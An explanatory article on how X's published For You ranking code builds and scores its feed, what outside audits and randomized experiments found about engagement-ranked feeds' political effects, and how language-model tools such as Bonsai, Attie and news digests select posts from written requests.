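X's For You feed is the only large engagement-predicting feed whose code is public. X released the code in January 2026, revised it on 15 May and expanded it on 13 August. The August update, which added the ranking weights, made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

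### Building the pool

When a user opens the app, X's software fetches their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gets posts mainly from two systems. Thunder stores recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches for posts from other accounts.

Phoenix searches by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network turns the user's history into a vector, and another turns each post into one. Training adjusts both networks so that users' vectors match those of posts they are likely to engage with. To measure how well two vectors match, the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the results.

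Suppose a user's vector is (0.9, 0.2), a cricket post's is (0.8, 0.1) and a recipe's is (0.1, 0.9). The cricket post scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while the recipe scores 0.27, so the cricket post is more likely to enter the pool. Real vectors are much longer. The small model that X released for outsiders to run uses 256 numbers per vector, and none of them has a label such as "cricket".

A post that matches nothing in the user's past may never reach the ranking model, however good it is.

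Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from muted accounts or contain muted words. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the age limit as 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the August code, found that the limit depends on where a post came from.

### Predicting what the user will do

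A second Phoenix model, the one X adapted from Grok, ranks the remaining posts. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In May, X listed 15 actions that the model predicts for each post. Eleven are mostly positive: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four are choosing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August the model was making about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

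In the January and May code, the ranking model takes in the user's past actions, along with numbers that identify the user, the posts and their authors, and predicts the user's next actions. The model is linked to Grok, but unlike a chatbot, which takes in words and predicts the next word, it does not receive the text of the posts. Two posts that make opposite claims can therefore get the same score if the same kinds of people respond to them.

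X has too many users and posts to store a separate vector for each, so it runs each user's or post's ID through several hash functions, which convert the ID into row numbers in a fixed-size table of vectors. Two posts may share one row, but they are unlikely to share all their rows.

A transformer normally lets the parts of its input influence each other. X blocks this between candidate posts, so a post's score depends on the user and not on the other posts in the batch. X can then store scores and reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that refreshing the feed within three minutes may just reshuffle a stored set of up to 750 scored posts. But scoring posts independently means X needs separate rules to keep the feed varied.

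### From predictions to a score

X combines the predicted probabilities in a weighted sum, with one weight for each action:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

In August the weight was 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link, according to Antipov. Unwelcome actions had negative weights, such as −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report.

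The table below applies four of these weights to three invented posts with invented probabilities. The real sum has many more terms.

| | Informative article | Cat photo | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | 4% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply (weight 5) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Chance of copying the link (weight 20) | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Chance of "not interested" (weight −43.2) | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
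| **Score** | **0.068** | **0.057** | **0.052** |
| **Score if a reply has a weight of 20** | **0.098** | **0.087** | **0.277** |

The article's first score is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 + 0.003 × 20 − 0.0005 × 43.2 = 0.068. It ranks first because the user might pass it on, while the argument ranks last. The argument overtakes the article once the reply weight passes about 6.3, and at a weight of 20 it ranks first by a wide margin, although nothing about the posts or the user has changed.

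A reply weight of 20 is plausible. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X began boosting posts from "mutuals", people who follow each other. The August code does this by adding 15 to the reply weight for a mutual's original posts. If the three authors were all mutuals of the user, the bottom row would apply.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Many people missed this and claimed that one report cancelled out 468 likes, because a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234. X added a note the next day explaining how the weights work. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.020 to the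 post's score and the possible report subtracts only 0.009.

### Weights that keep moving

Twitter published an earlier set of weights in 2023. Likes and reposts had the same weights as in August 2026, but a reply had a weight of 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, 150 times that of a like. With the 2023 reply weight and the other August weights, the argument in the table would also have come first.

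This shows that X can change what the feed rewards without retraining the model that makes the predictions. It doesn't prove that X now values replies less, because the two systems predict different actions and the newer one gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other.

X has kept adjusting the weights since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outside reader's account of an early December release, Mick reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, and "not interested" counted 86 times as much as a like in August but 79 times as much in December. The penalty had therefore become milder relative to likes, although Mick describes it as tougher. With the December weights, the cat photo would score 0.074 and move ahead of the article, which would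 score 0.070.

### After the sum

The weighted sum is not the final score. X reduces the scores of repeated posts from the same author. The multiplier in the August settings works out as:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

Here n is the number of posts by that author already ranked higher. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. No post loses more than three quarters of its score this way.

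X also multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction. If the article in the table's first ranking came from an account the user doesn't follow, and the other two posts came from followed accounts, the article's score would drop to 0.051 and it would fall from first place to last.

Two other adjustments help posts that the sum would leave out. One lifts a post to around 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. The other selects high-scoring posts that are not too similar to each other.

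The software then selects 50 posts, although the user sees only 35, to allow for removals. It checks them again for problems such as spam, violence or deletion, and keeps only one branch of any conversation. The checks are stricter for strangers' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted 26 checks that do not apply when the user follows the author, so a post can remain visible to its author's followers while almost no one else sees it. The software may then move posts so that advertisements don't appear beside unsuitable ones.

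### What Grok reads

Elon Musk, X's owner, said in May 2025 that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm, and in October that Grok would read more than 100 million posts a day. People could reasonably have taken this to mean that a chatbot would judge each post on its merits.

Grok reads posts on X through a service called Grox, which is separate from the ranking model. Grox detects spam, sorts posts into categories and helps enforce the platform's rules. It can keep a post out of the feed or label it. Musk's claim about how much Grok reads could therefore be accurate even if Grok doesn't choose the best posts.

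The division between the two is getting less clear. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that seem designed to provoke replies, shares or clicks, and Mick reports that Grok's spam check applies them. X says of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." In the table's bottom row, this label would cut the argument's score from 0.277 to −0.023. Mick thinks the rule is probably active, but couldn't confirm it because the public code lacks the final switch.

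This would be a significant change, because the weighted sum counts a reply to an interesting question and a reply to obvious bait as equally valuable. A language model that reads the post might be able to distinguish them, though its judgement also needs checking. Musk also announced changes in October 2026 that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

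### Are the hand-made rules gone?

X wrote in its description of the 2026 system that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a piece of information that a model uses, such as a score for an author's reputation, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb. According to X, the model now learns from users' behaviour what is relevant to them, so engineers don't have to specify it.

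This describes the ranking model's main inputs fairly but is misleading about the whole feed. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter that examined the May code, found that it still uses a weighted sum tuned by engineers, which the newsletter had assumed was gone. The sum covers 22 actions. People at X also chose the reduction for repeated authors, the 0.75 for strangers and the bonus for mutuals. The August code includes a filter written specifically for Brazil's 2026 elections.

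The bonus for mutuals suggests that the model hadn't learned from behaviour alone how much users value posts from people they know. If it had, X would have had little reason to add 15 to a weight by hand. Hutchinson thought the tweak shouldn't have been needed.

Removing a hand-made rule can also make a system harder to check. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers by four for users who followed them and by two for others. Anyone could read those numbers and object to them. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer applied these explicit boosts, but the ranking model received each author's subscription status as an input. The model might have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status, and no one can tell which from the code alone.

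The same difficulty applies to arguments about politics. A January 2026 comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Musk no longer needed his worldview written into the code, because the model had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is plausible because the published weights count replies in a post's favor whatever their tone. But the weights don't show which posts get high predictions, and finding that out requires studying the feed itself. A Stanford-led team did so and concluded that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest (Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026)).

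### How much can an outsider inspect?

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published a systematic attempt to audit X's recommendation code. They examined the older repository, which Twitter made public in 2023 and X last updated in September 2025, not the one from 2026. The version they used, commit c54bec0, has about 615,000 lines.

They worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished feed, tracing each decision to whatever produced it. They could trace some decisions entirely within the release, but others led to a model, list or setting that X had left out, which they called a dead end. They also checked whether the current system could reach each piece of code. Without that check, 36 references to missing settings would have misled them, because those references belonged to 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer used.

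They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The 48-hour age limit |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the release |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls on another system, and what it gets back | The ranking model; Grok's labels |
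| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. They concluded that the parts that decide which posts appear, and in what order, were among the hardest to inspect. For example, an outsider could see that the code removes a post if the spam filter is on and Grok labels the post spam, but not what makes Grok apply the label.

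Using Grok made this problem worse. The older system used classifiers whose design was visible, though their trained values were not. A language model's output depends on its prompt and training, and may change if the model is run again on the same post. One of Grok's labels was for a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label did not affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release to contradict that. However, the code could also record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user had received, though this logging was off by default.

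The audit could show that a mechanism existed in the code, but not that X was using it or how much difference it made. X's later releases have filled some of the gaps. Bekavac and Mayer wrote that publishing values such as the ranking weights would move those parts from Class II to Class I, and X published weights for the newer system in August.

The model that produces the probabilities is a bigger gap. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, says X published the model's design but not the trained values that the live feed uses. An outsider can therefore repeat the arithmetic in the table above, but can't calculate the real probabilities to put into it. The guide also lists Grox's prompts and several safety thresholds as missing.

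Outsiders also can't tell from the code alone whether X is running what it published. In July 2026 Musk promised to release the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

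## What do engagement-ranked feeds do to what people see and believe?

Researchers can find out what a feed does without reading its code. They randomly give some people the ranked feed and others a chronological one, then compare what each group sees and thinks. Ranking greatly changes what people see, but its effect on opinion is smaller and harder to detect. One large experiment on X found that ranking affected opinions, while another on Facebook and Instagram found almost no effect.

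### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited them, and X had no part in the study. Beforehand, 76% used the ranked For You feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

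Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
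| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

The last column comes from a model that compares each person's two feeds, so it differs slightly from what the raw shares would give.

The biggest change was a drop in news posts. Out of every 100 posts, the ranked feed had about 15 fewer from news organisations but only about three more with conservative content. Its posts also averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781. Part of that gap exists because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes.

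This feed leaned right compared with the chronological feed, because ranking helped conservative posts more than liberal ones. But liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

The researchers measured effects on opinion separately for people who had started on each feed. Of the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, about half switched to the ranked one. After seven weeks, the switchers scored 4.7 points higher than those who stayed on a 100-point measure of how far they shared Republican policy priorities, such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

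On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the switchers scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

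The ranked feed did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did find that posts chosen by Twitter's ranking made users feel worse about the other side, but they asked users about the posts themselves, not about their attitudes weeks later.

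Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on political opinions. In this comparison, 3,759 people had started on the ranked feed, three times as many as in the other comparison, so a shift of 0.12 standard deviations back towards liberal positions would very probably have shown up.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those who did will still see the activists' posts if they switch back to the chronological feed.

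The researchers tested this by comparing both groups' chronological feeds at the end of the study. For every 100 posts, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed contained about nine more from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of 60%. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

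This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people. Nobody in the study turned the ranking on and then off again, so the researchers relied on people who were already using the ranked feed when the study began to infer that its effects last.

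Those people may differ from the ones who had chosen the chronological feed, who were slightly older and more likely to have a degree and to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but a survey cannot measure every difference. People who choose to turn off a default may react differently to being put back on it.

The experiment also doesn't show why ranking favoured conservative posts. It took place about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative. That is plausible, but studies of a feed's output can't confirm it because, as Bekavac and Mayer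 point out, they can show what a system does, but not why.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

The best-known evidence that ranking doesn't change opinions comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave a random group of consenting users on each a chronological feed, while others kept the usual ranked feed.

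In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported that users spent much less time on the platforms when their feeds were not ranked. Their feeds also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, the researchers found only "limited evidence" that these changes affected users' political attitudes or their behaviour off the platforms.

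A related experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. This cut the share of political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Participants' knowledge of the news declined, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

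These results are compatible with those from X. Both projects found that switching ranking off had little effect on opinions in the short run, but only the X study also tested switching it on. The Facebook users had seen a ranked feed before the experiment, so the experiment provides little evidence of how that feed had already affected their views or their choice of friends and pages.

In experiments where people leave a platform altogether, they also lose access to the accounts they follow, and the results are mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, quitting during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

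### The dispute over the emergency measures

Meta changed its usual ranked feed during the experiment. After the election on 3 November 2020, it introduced emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counted 63 such changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment. The 2023 paper had not reported these changes. From a separate Meta data set on news articles, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24%.

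This matters most for the claim that ranking protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. If the emergency measures reduced that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, a gap of 22% instead of 41%.

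That correction is rough. The measures began almost halfway through the experiment, so applying the full 24% throughout probably overcorrects, but a wave of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism alongside an editorial. The editorial said Meta's emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could hardly have guessed from this that the system had changed during the study.

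The criticism is less damaging to the finding on attitudes. Meta's cleanup of the ranked feed widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, yet opinions barely changed. However, the measures may also have made the ranked feed calmer in other ways, and the public doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of them.

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same collaboration, has similar strengths and weaknesses. The researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from some users' feeds for three months around the election. Those users' exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but their beliefs and attitudes did not measurably change.

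Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the study's limitations in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, and it could remove only posts from sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. The emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in everyone's feed. Of the 30 authors, 12 were current or former Meta employees.

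Another limit of all these experiments is that they change the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians, activists and publishers keep writing for the ranked feed that everyone else uses. If ranking has made political posts angrier in general, people with chronological feeds see the angrier posts too, so comparing them with people who have ranked feeds won't reveal the effect.

### Does ranking favour one political side?

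When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed, eventually nearly two million accounts. In 2021, before Musk bought the company, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues at Twitter compared how widely posts by elected politicians spread in that group and among users with the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted posts from the mainstream right more than those from the mainstream left. Musk therefore can't be solely responsible for the lean that Gauthier and colleagues measured in 2023.

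Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in place of people in a more recent audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the presidential election. GPT-4o, a language model, controlled each account and selected which posts to like and whom to follow, based on one of 14 invented personas with a fixed age, location and political outlook. Each account had four sessions a day on each feed.

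The researchers calculated what they call amplification, the percentage by which a type of post's share of the For You feed exceeds its share of the Following feed. If political posts make up 10% of Following and 12% of For You, their amplification is 20%.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
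| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Setting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Right-leaning posts did better in the ranked feed whatever the account's politics, so showing people posts they agreed with does not fully explain the result. Amplification of 23.3% means that a feed of 100 posts would have about 18 right-leaning posts instead of 15, a smaller change than the percentage may suggest.

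The study has an advantage over studies of people, because the personas' politics were fixed before X showed them anything and could not change in response. But the accounts were new, and their instructions encouraged them to act on at least one post in five. X may choose posts quite differently for a long-standing user who mostly reads. The study also took place in the weeks after a Republican victory, which were an unusual time.

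In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with automated accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. The accounts watched partisan videos, then recorded the roughly 394,000 videos TikTok recommended. The skew towards Republican content matches the one on X, but accounts that consistently watch one party's videos are not typical users.

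*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, 2026) audits YouTube's French News section during the 2022 presidential campaign and describes structural asymmetries in what it recommended. The audit used browsers with no viewing history, so these asymmetries can't have come from individual viewers' tastes.

All of the X data here come from 2024 or earlier, before X published the ranking model adapted from Grok. X has also changed its ranking weights, so the direction and size of the political lean could have changed.

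### Filter bubbles are weaker than many people feared

Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* popularised the fear that personalised feeds hide whatever doesn't match people's beliefs. People do mostly see views from their own side, but ranking is often not the main cause.

In the X experiment, 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds were conservative. Ranking raised this to 9.3%, so Democrats saw more posts from the other side in the ranked feed than they did from the accounts they followed. Among Republicans and independents, ranking raised the conservative share from 52.4% to 54.2%. But it boosted posts by activists on the user's own side more than posts by activists on the other side.

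The agents' accounts showed a similar imbalance. The ranked feed showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts and right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. Morosini and colleagues call this an "asymmetric echo chamber".

The Stanford-led team that criticised X for treating outrage as interest also found that posts from followed accounts tended to reflect users' values, while the posts that ranking amplified tended to clash with them (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). Ranking therefore did something close to the opposite of creating a bubble. The team collected the feeds in September and October 2024 from 715 American users who had answered a questionnaire about values such as tolerance and dominance.

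The mismatch was greater for Democrats. Because the study was observational, the researchers couldn't tell whether X had more right-wing posts to show or Democrats were readier to argue with posts they disliked. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the amount of ragebait X recommends has since fallen about tenfold, according to ITHome's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese report carried by the news site ifeng. It would take an outside audit to confirm this.

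Seeing more posts from the other side is not necessarily an improvement, because a feed that selects opponents' most infuriating posts gives a poor picture of what most of them think.

Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that also found little evidence of filter bubbles. On Facebook, content from like-minded sources was common in 2020. One of the Meta experiments tested a frequently proposed remedy, showing people less of this content, and found no change in political attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the project's results as a sign of how little changes to a feed can do to reduce polarization. These results don't prove that bubbles are harmless, since a few months of different posts may not undo years of similar ones.

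Personalisation can also narrow what people read even when it has no political slant. On the German news site that tested an editor against software, readers' clicks became more concentrated on their favourite subjects. Someone who reads only about football may see as few opposing political views as a committed partisan does.

Averages can also hide a minority of users who are in a bubble. These include some conservative Facebook users, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all the content from those sources, UTS reported. For the most exposed 2.5%, about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups came from such sources. Removing posts from untrustworthy sources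 had no measurable effect on heavy consumers either, although the estimates for them were less precise.

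## How does a language model or AI agent choose?

A language model can choose posts by reading them, whereas a feed that predicts engagement relies on how people respond to them. The model can therefore choose posts for someone who has never clicked on anything, as long as somebody has written down what to look for.

Suppose a reader asks for "local politics and cricket, no celebrities", and there are five invented headlines to choose from. The table shows how a model that understands text well would probably apply this request and two variations on it.

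| Headline | "Local politics and cricket, no celebrities" | "Local politics and cricket, no celebrity gossip" | "Local politics involving cricket, no celebrities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council votes to close two libraries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Captain's century saves the Test match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Film star opens new cricket pavilion | No | Yes | No |
| Mayor's brother wins contract to rebuild cricket ground | Yes | Yes | Yes |
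| Rail union calls national strike for Friday | No | No | No |

A keyword filter for "politics" or "cricket" would find only the headlines about the film star and the mayor's brother. It would miss those about the council vote and the Test match, which contain neither word.

Small changes in wording change which stories are selected. Adding "gossip" lets in the film star's story, since opening a pavilion isn't gossip, and replacing "and" with "involving" leaves a single story. The wording also leaves some decisions to the model, which might count a famous captain as a celebrity and drop the Test match. None of the three requests picks up the rail strike, even if the reader plans to travel on Friday. An editor would probably have put it on the front page without being asked.

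### Scoring posts against a description

The simplest design has the model label or score each post separately. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that does this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds for its users. A user describes the feed they want, and the software then works in four steps:

1. Plan. The language model GPT-4o turns the description into five to eight single-word search terms and uses them to search a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs", which are sets of accounts to follow. It also drafts rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit both the sources and the rules.
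2. Collect. The software takes up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and checks for new ones every half hour.
3. Score. GPT-4o reads each post, including any pictures, and scores it from 0 to 10 against the rules. Posts that match a "never show" rule get 0 and disappear.
4. Order. The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights that depend on the style the user picks.

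To combine the rankings, the software multiplies a post's position in each one by that ranking's weight and adds up the results. The post with the lowest total goes first. Suppose post A is 1st for relevance but 3rd for recency and popularity, while post B is 2nd for relevance, 1st for recency and 2nd for popularity. With equal weights, A's total is 2.33 and B's is 1.67, so B goes first. If relevance has a weight of 80% and the others 10% each, the totals are 1.4 for A and 1.9 for B, so A goes first.

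Bonsai measures popularity by adding likes, three times the number of reposts and twice the number of replies. Other people's engagement therefore still affects the order, although the user's own clicks don't.

The planning step is cruder than the scoring step. Someone who asks for thoughtful posts about climate policy may get sources that just match the words "climate" and "policy", because feed titles and descriptions don't reliably show whether the posts are thoughtful. GPT-4o can then reject thoughtless posts, but it can't find good ones that the search missed.

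The user's description is also only part of the instruction. The scoring prompt that El Malki and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o includes the sentence "The user wants a diverse feed that includes content beyond their specific preferences". It tells the model to include neutral posts by default, whether or not the user asked for variety. This is a reasonable precaution against echo chambers, but it is the researchers' preference. They published the prompt, so anyone can object to it, whereas a commercial feed's prompt could contain a similar sentence that users never see.

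Bluesky has since built its own tool, Attie. It runs on Anthropic's model Claude, and Jay Graber stepped down as Bluesky's chief executive to work on it, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). One sample request on Attie's website is for "electronic music and experimental sound", according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*.

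Bluesky describes Attie as a coding agent that builds the feed a user has described. This suggests that the model may write a feed's rules once instead of reading every post, as Bonsai does. Fixed rules would take less computation to run, but the model would have to anticipate future posts when writing them. In October 2026 Bluesky extended Attie beyond feeds to making websites, games and quizzes, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026).

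### From a pile of articles to a front page

A model that scores posts one at a time can give ten reports of the same earthquake a high score each. If it is given a shortlist to consider together, it can drop the repeats and leave room for other stories.

Patrick Meenan, a programmer, combined both methods in a news site that he built mainly for himself. Meenan (2026), in *news-tldr.com*, explains the whole process and links to the code. The site updates every hour and covers the past 72 hours, using sources he picked from the left and right, inside and outside the United States. Its software:

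1. fetches new articles from the chosen sources;
2. has a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, extract each article's main points, rate its "impact" and flag paid content;
3. has the same model group articles about one event, passing doubtful cases to the larger Gemini 3.7 Flash;
4. has the small model collect important claims, each with an exact quotation from an article;
5. has the larger model write a neutral headline and two bullet points from those claims alone;
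6. checks every claim against the quotations in a separate pass;
7. has the larger model choose the top stories and put related ones together.

Meenan decided the order of these steps in advance, so his program has less freedom than an agent that decides where to search next. But models still make most of the choices. The cheapest model has more influence than its price suggests, because it rates each article's impact before the larger model receives any articles. If it underrates an important court ruling, the larger model may never receive the article and so be unable to correct the mistake.

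"Impact" also needs a definition. A tax change that costs millions of people a little money and a factory closure that puts 500 people out of work both have an impact. Which one the model ranks higher depends on the criteria in the prompt, or on the model's defaults if the prompt gives none.

Digest services do similar work for individual customers. Noscroll, which launched in April 2026, reads X, Reddit, Hacker News, Substack and news sites, then sends summaries with links at times the user sets, according to Trend Hunter's *Noscroll Launches Its Noscroll AI Agent To Read Feeds For You* (2026). Users can ask follow-up questions by text message and recommend sources. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, does research overnight based on the user's past chats and feedback, then presents the results as cards in the morning.

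These services don't need clicks, but they still use personal history. Noscroll asks new users to connect their accounts and share their likes, bookmarks and followed sources. The agent may then base its choices partly on a written request and partly on behaviour that an engagement-ranked feed shaped.

### Adding a request to an existing feed

The largest platforms have mostly kept their ranking systems and added a box for written requests. A language model turns each request into signals, which the ranking system uses along with its other data about the user.

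Google announced such a feature in August 2026 for Discover, the feed of articles and videos in its app. Users can open a menu on any item and type what they want more or less of. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026) gives examples of requests for eco-friendly ideas for a new kitchen and for videos about weekend road trips without camping. She says the feed adjusts immediately and saves the request.

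The best outside description comes from 1492.vision, a company that sells Discover data to publishers. *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026) reports on test accounts the company had followed since December 2025, when the feature was still an experiment. Google's software turned each request into "see more" or "see less" actions. It then usually looked for content on related subjects, and otherwise expanded the request into several searches. Items found this way were labeled "You asked to see".

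Most of this content had almost never appeared in Discover before, according to 1492.vision. It included articles from the local news site Mississippi Today and vegan recipes from little-known creators. If that is typical, a request can add to the candidate pool as well as reorder it. But the company gave no figures, and it only inferred from its observations that a language model interprets the requests.

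YouTube announced Custom Feeds in September 2026. A language model turns a user's request into a feed that updates itself and appears under its own tab on the home page, according to Astro Awani's *YouTube lancar Custom Feeds untuk pengalaman tontonan lebih peribadi* (2026). Users can save several feeds, and YouTube planned to introduce them gradually in the United States that autumn. The separate tab lets users compare the requested feed with their usual one.

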